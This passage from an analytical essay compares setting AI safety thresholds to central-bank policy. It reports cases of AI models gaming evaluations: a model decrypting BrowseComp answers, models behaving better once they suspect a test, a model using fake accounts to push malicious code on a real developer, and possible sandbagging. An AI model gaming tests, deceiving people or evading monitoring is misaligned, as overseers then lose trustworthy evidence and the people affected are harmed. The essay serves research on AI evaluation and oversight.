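| 2 years | 0.5% | 8% | 17% |
| 5 years | about 0% | 2% | 13% |

A year without a disaster is strong evidence of safety if harm takes six months to appear after a model's release, but almost no evidence if it takes ten years. Nobody knows the delay for AI-assisted weapons, but someone who started a project with help from a model released today might easily need two years. At its recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 28 points in that time. The lack of a disaster so far is therefore decent evidence about the models of 2023 but poor evidence about the newest ones.

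A fast, recent advance makes this worse because it leaves a larger legacy. With an average delay of two years, the legacy would be 16% if the whole 20% risk had come six months ago, but about 10% if it had come in four yearly steps of 5% each, the last of them six months ago.

What a planner should do about a high legacy is less obvious. If we leave out the discount for harm that comes later, the expected cost of one more step in Liski and Salanié's model is:

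cost = (1 − L) × h × D + L × D′

L is the legacy, h is the chance that the step crosses the threshold if no earlier step has, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. D′ is the extra damage if a catastrophe already under way strikes after the system has advanced one more step.

If h is 1%, D is $10 trillion and L is zero, the step costs $100 billion. If L is instead 50% and D′ is $20 billion, the cost falls to $60 billion, so the planner should go further because it is probably too late anyway. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If L is 50% but D′ is $500 billion, the cost rises to $300 billion and the planner should be more careful. In their pandemic example, a planner in the second case imposes an early, strict lockdown, then relaxes it as time passes and the health system does not collapse.

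Most AI dangers look more like the second case. A stronger model would probably make an attack worse, and a developer that hosts its own model can still add classifiers or withdraw it. Fatalism is a little more justified for published weights, because withdrawing them achieves little, but the publisher can still decline to release a stronger model.

The model also shows that a delay before harm appears weakens a common defence of existing products, that they have been on sale for a while and nothing terrible has happened. The defence would be sound if there were no delay, because a planner who had gone further than was wise and met no harm would know that the present level was safe and could stay there. When harm can appear late, the planner may be right to step back for a time.

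Optimal policy may look erratic. Tankov (2025) modelled emission cuts when the remaining carbon budget is uncertain and measurement noise makes it hard to detect that a tipping point has passed. The best policy alternated between periods of strong and weak cuts as the perceived likelihood of having passed the tipping point rose and fell. A developer that tightens its safeguards and later loosens them may likewise be behaving sensibly, but an outsider would need to see the evidence behind the changes to distinguish them from backsliding.

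### Who produces the numbers

Orphanides could show what went wrong in the 1970s because the government published its estimates of potential output at the time and libraries kept them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports errors in its own statistics on a schedule. Central banks have private estimates too, and the Federal Reserve keeps its staff forecasts confidential for about five years, but those forecasts start from statistics that another agency collects and publishes.

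AI developers mostly test their own models and decide what to publish. The evidence METR found most informative about Anthropic's research pace is still redacted. Few companies have set up much internal checking. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so a model can pass while the danger from the whole industry rises. This is rather like the Federal Reserve judging American inflation acceptable because Britain's was higher.

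The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' AI models, is perhaps the closest equivalent to a statistics agency. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 models. But AISI tests what companies give it access to. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that such testing has limited value if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no obligation to listen to them. A statistics agency has no veto over interest rates either, but its figures are public, so a central bank that ignores them has to do so openly.

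The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could narrow this gap, and would narrow it much more if they could publish a fixed set of measures on fixed dates, including any that are awkward for the company.

### Goodhart's law

Central banks faced a further problem when they used a statistic to guide policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was thinking of bank deposits and the money supply, which had moved fairly predictably with spending and interest rates. A government could therefore apparently hold down inflation by limiting the growth of deposits and the money supply.

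On and off from 1973 to 1980, Britain penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow through tradable bills that did not appear on the banks' balance sheets, so the money supply figures looked restrained while lending continued. When the government abolished the penalties in 1980, much of the lending moved back onto the banks' balance sheets and the measured money supply jumped, a few months after ministers had made slowing its growth central to their plan against inflation.

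The unemployment thresholds of 2012 and 2013 mostly avoided this problem because no employer had anything to gain by moving the national figure. AI tests are more vulnerable to it, since a developer wants high scores on benchmarks that sell its product and low scores on tests where a high score would require expensive safeguards. Training can push a model toward either result even if no one intends it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the risk of "Goodharting" in its discussion of the training process.

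A model can also find a way around a test by itself. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score obtained this way overstates the model's search ability, though decrypting the answers shows a different, impressive ability.

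### Models that recognise tests

Banks in the 1970s reacted to a rule they knew about, whereas current AI models often work out that they are being tested without being told. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which examine how a model chooses to behave, for instance whether it sabotages a task or cheats when it has the chance.

In December 2026 AISI reported on its recent testing in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

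A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and neither the thought nor the belief necessarily changes what it does. But when a model considers the possibility in 96% of runs, researchers have very little to compare, because only 20 runs in 500 would show how it behaves when the thought has not occurred to it.

Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 30% of cases when it does not suspect a test and in 5% when it does. If it suspects a test half the time, researchers will measure a rate of 17.5%. If its successor has the same tendencies but suspects a test 96% of the time, they will measure 6%, an apparent improvement of about two thirds. A developer that had promised to act at 10% would conclude that it no longer needed to, but users who rarely make the model suspicious would still see misbehaviour in nearly 30% of cases.

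The size of the effect in real models is disputed. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The paper criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without those estimates, nobody can correct the test results.

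One small experiment suggests that a model's behaviour can change a lot when it is told it is in a benchmark. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, then added a line to the prompt explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because it had seemed the most informative, so the size of the drop may not carry over to others.

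A finding by OpenAI's researchers seems to conflict with this. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results a lot. The correct objective and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

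The two findings may fit together. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that its behaviour was being measured. If so, the model's guess about the test's purpose is what matters. A wrong guess can make a safe model look unsafe, so the bias does not always favour the developer.

People can honestly disagree about whether models are getting safer. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models later behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of training or because the models were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

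A model's belief that a situation is simulated is also a weak excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would suffer. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

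Under that advice, a failed alignment test is still a useful warning sign, but a passed one is less reassuring with each generation of models. The problem extends beyond a few American companies. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to near American levels within months.

The central-bank record has no close parallel to models' awareness of tests. Estimates of the output gap were badly wrong, but overheating did not become harder to detect as it got worse. The margin formula treats measurement error as unrelated to the level of ability. If awareness of tests grows with ability, the error gets larger as the model nears the threshold, and a fixed margin will not cover it. Tests of what a model *can* do are less vulnerable, because developers can train the model on the task and see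 how far it gets, but a model that deliberately held back would cause the same problem in those tests.

### One interest rate, several developers

When the Federal Reserve raises its rate, borrowing costs rise across the American economy, and no rival central bank can offer American households the old rate in dollars. An AI developer that stops scaling controls only its own models. Suppose it leads its nearest competitor by three months and pauses for a year. The competitor catches up after three months and keeps going, so the pause delays the world's most capable model by three months at most. During the other nine months, the developer falls behind without delaying anyone else.

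The tipping-point literature also includes versions of this problem. In Chen's model, as summarised by Liski and Salanié, several firms face a common threshold, but only the firm that exceeds it bears the cost. In Diekert's model, anyone who crosses the threshold imposes a cost on everybody. A pandemic or a runaway AI system would fit Diekert's model. Each developer then has a reason to be less careful than developers collectively would like, in addition to the time inconsistency that weakens its own promises.

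When only one developer acts, safeguards lose less of their value than pauses do. Good classifiers on one company's models take away one source of help for attackers, even if others remain, and an attacker who has to use a weaker model is worse off. The comparison with central banks is therefore more useful for deciding when one developer should protect its models than for deciding when AI development as a whole should slow down. A government, or an agreement between governments, is the closer counterpart to a central bank for the second decision.

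### Pace and experience

Three decades of quarterly figures were not enough to measure the output gap reliably, and METR had only about a year of data when it estimated the recent pace of progress at Anthropic. The pace of AI progress can also change far more than economic growth, and new training methods have more than once changed what the tests measure.

Central bankers also have data on what happens after their threshold is crossed. They have seen many episodes of high inflation in many countries, so they can roughly estimate how much an overheated economy raises prices. No AI developer has data from a model that caused a catastrophe, so developers rely on argument, small trials and expert guesses to link a test score to the harm it is meant to indicate. More years of benchmark data would improve forecasts of the score but would do little to show how much harm a given score implies.

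### Where developers are better placed

An AI developer has some advantages over a central banker. The most basic is that the developer decides when to train the next model. An economy keeps moving while a committee waits for next month's figures, but if a developer stops training, its own models improve only through better prompts and tools.

A developer can also test a model before release, whereas a central bank cannot try an interest rate of 5% on a copy of the economy before setting it. Experiments are easier for developers to run. For example, peralice ran the same model with and without one line of text, which is a cleaner test of cause and effect than most monetary economists get.

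Developers can also retest saved models, whereas economists can only reinterpret the records of the American economy of 1975. A developer that has kept the weights of a 2025 model can run a test invented in 2027 on it and find out whether an old judgment of safety was right. METR did much the same when it enlarged its set of tasks. Retesting old models routinely would be worthwhile because it would show how often the company's real-time estimates had been too low, and that record would give a better value for the error in the margin formula than a guess.

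Finally, a developer can act more selectively than a central bank. A change in interest rates affects house buyers and steelmakers alike, whereas a developer can block one kind of question, offer a model only to vetted biologists, or cut off a single customer. A false alarm does less harm when the response is selective, which is a reason to act on weaker evidence.

These advantages have limits. Employees use new models before outsiders test them, so testing before release does nothing about dangers inside the company. Access controls are useless once someone has stolen the weights. Rerunning tests on saved models will not help much if the models recognise the new tests too. Still, a careful developer could probably detect an ordinary rise in ability more reliably than a central bank can detect overheating. Interpreting the result and responding to it is harder.

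### Three views on waiting for warning signs

Defenders of if-then commitments, such as Karnofsky, argue that safeguards cost money and block legitimate work, and that nobody knows which dangers will appear or when. They do not claim that the tests are precise. Their best evidence that a threshold makes a company prepare is Anthropic's early biological safeguards.

The best reply is that those safeguards were affordable, whereas no test had yet triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company dropped it. Defenders can answer that the problem is companies enforcing their own rules, and that a government could enforce the same thresholds. That is fair, but defenders who say this give up the claim that voluntary commitments are enough.

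Others want development to halt before any warning sign appears. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to keep control of an AI system much more capable than people, and that there would be no second chance after a failure. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. This is also a conditional commitment, but its default is to stop until there is evidence of safety. The idea has some support inside the leading companies. According to a November 2026 Axios report, described in *OpenAI、Anthropic 内部出现分歧* (郑, 2026), people at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed keeping unreleased frontier models inside the company or even pausing training.

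The economics of delayed catastrophes gives this view its strongest support. If harm comes late, developers can't rely on waiting for it. A pause is informative because the legacy of past advances falls while nobody adds to it. But by the same formula, the pause would have to be long. With a starting legacy of 20% and an average delay of two years, six weeks without harm would lower the legacy only to 19%, and lowering it to 8% would take two years.

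Opponents reply that a halt of that length would need every country with advanced chips to comply, and that cheating may be hard to detect. Research on controlling strong models also needs strong models to study, and computing power would keep accumulating, so progress might speed up suddenly when the halt ended. Supporters can accept these as problems for a treaty to solve, but they have more trouble specifying what evidence would let development resume. If tests cannot show that a model is dangerous, they may also be unable to show that one is safe, and a temporary halt could then have no clear point at which to end.

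A third group thinks early restriction does more harm than it prevents. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly. That would leave time to adapt. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict access to the technology, which they think would concentrate power. People who share this view can point to the overlooked victims of the Federal Reserve's early rate rises, and to the 2025 laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no clear advantage.

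If AI-assisted medicine would eventually save a million lives a year, a restriction that delays it by three months would lead to 250,000 deaths. If the restriction guards against a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it is worth having if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill one million, the restriction has to lower the probability by more than 25 points. People on both sides of this argument often agree that delay would lead to deaths and that a pandemic would be terrible, but disagree by a factor of a hundred about how much a restriction would change the probability.

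The main weakness of the third view is that we can infer little about attackers from slow adoption by hospitals and factories, because an attacker needs only one working copy and does not have to reorganise anything. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly reply that attackers also need materials, skill and luck, but the laboratory trial cannot show how much these needs still hinder a determined attacker using today's models.
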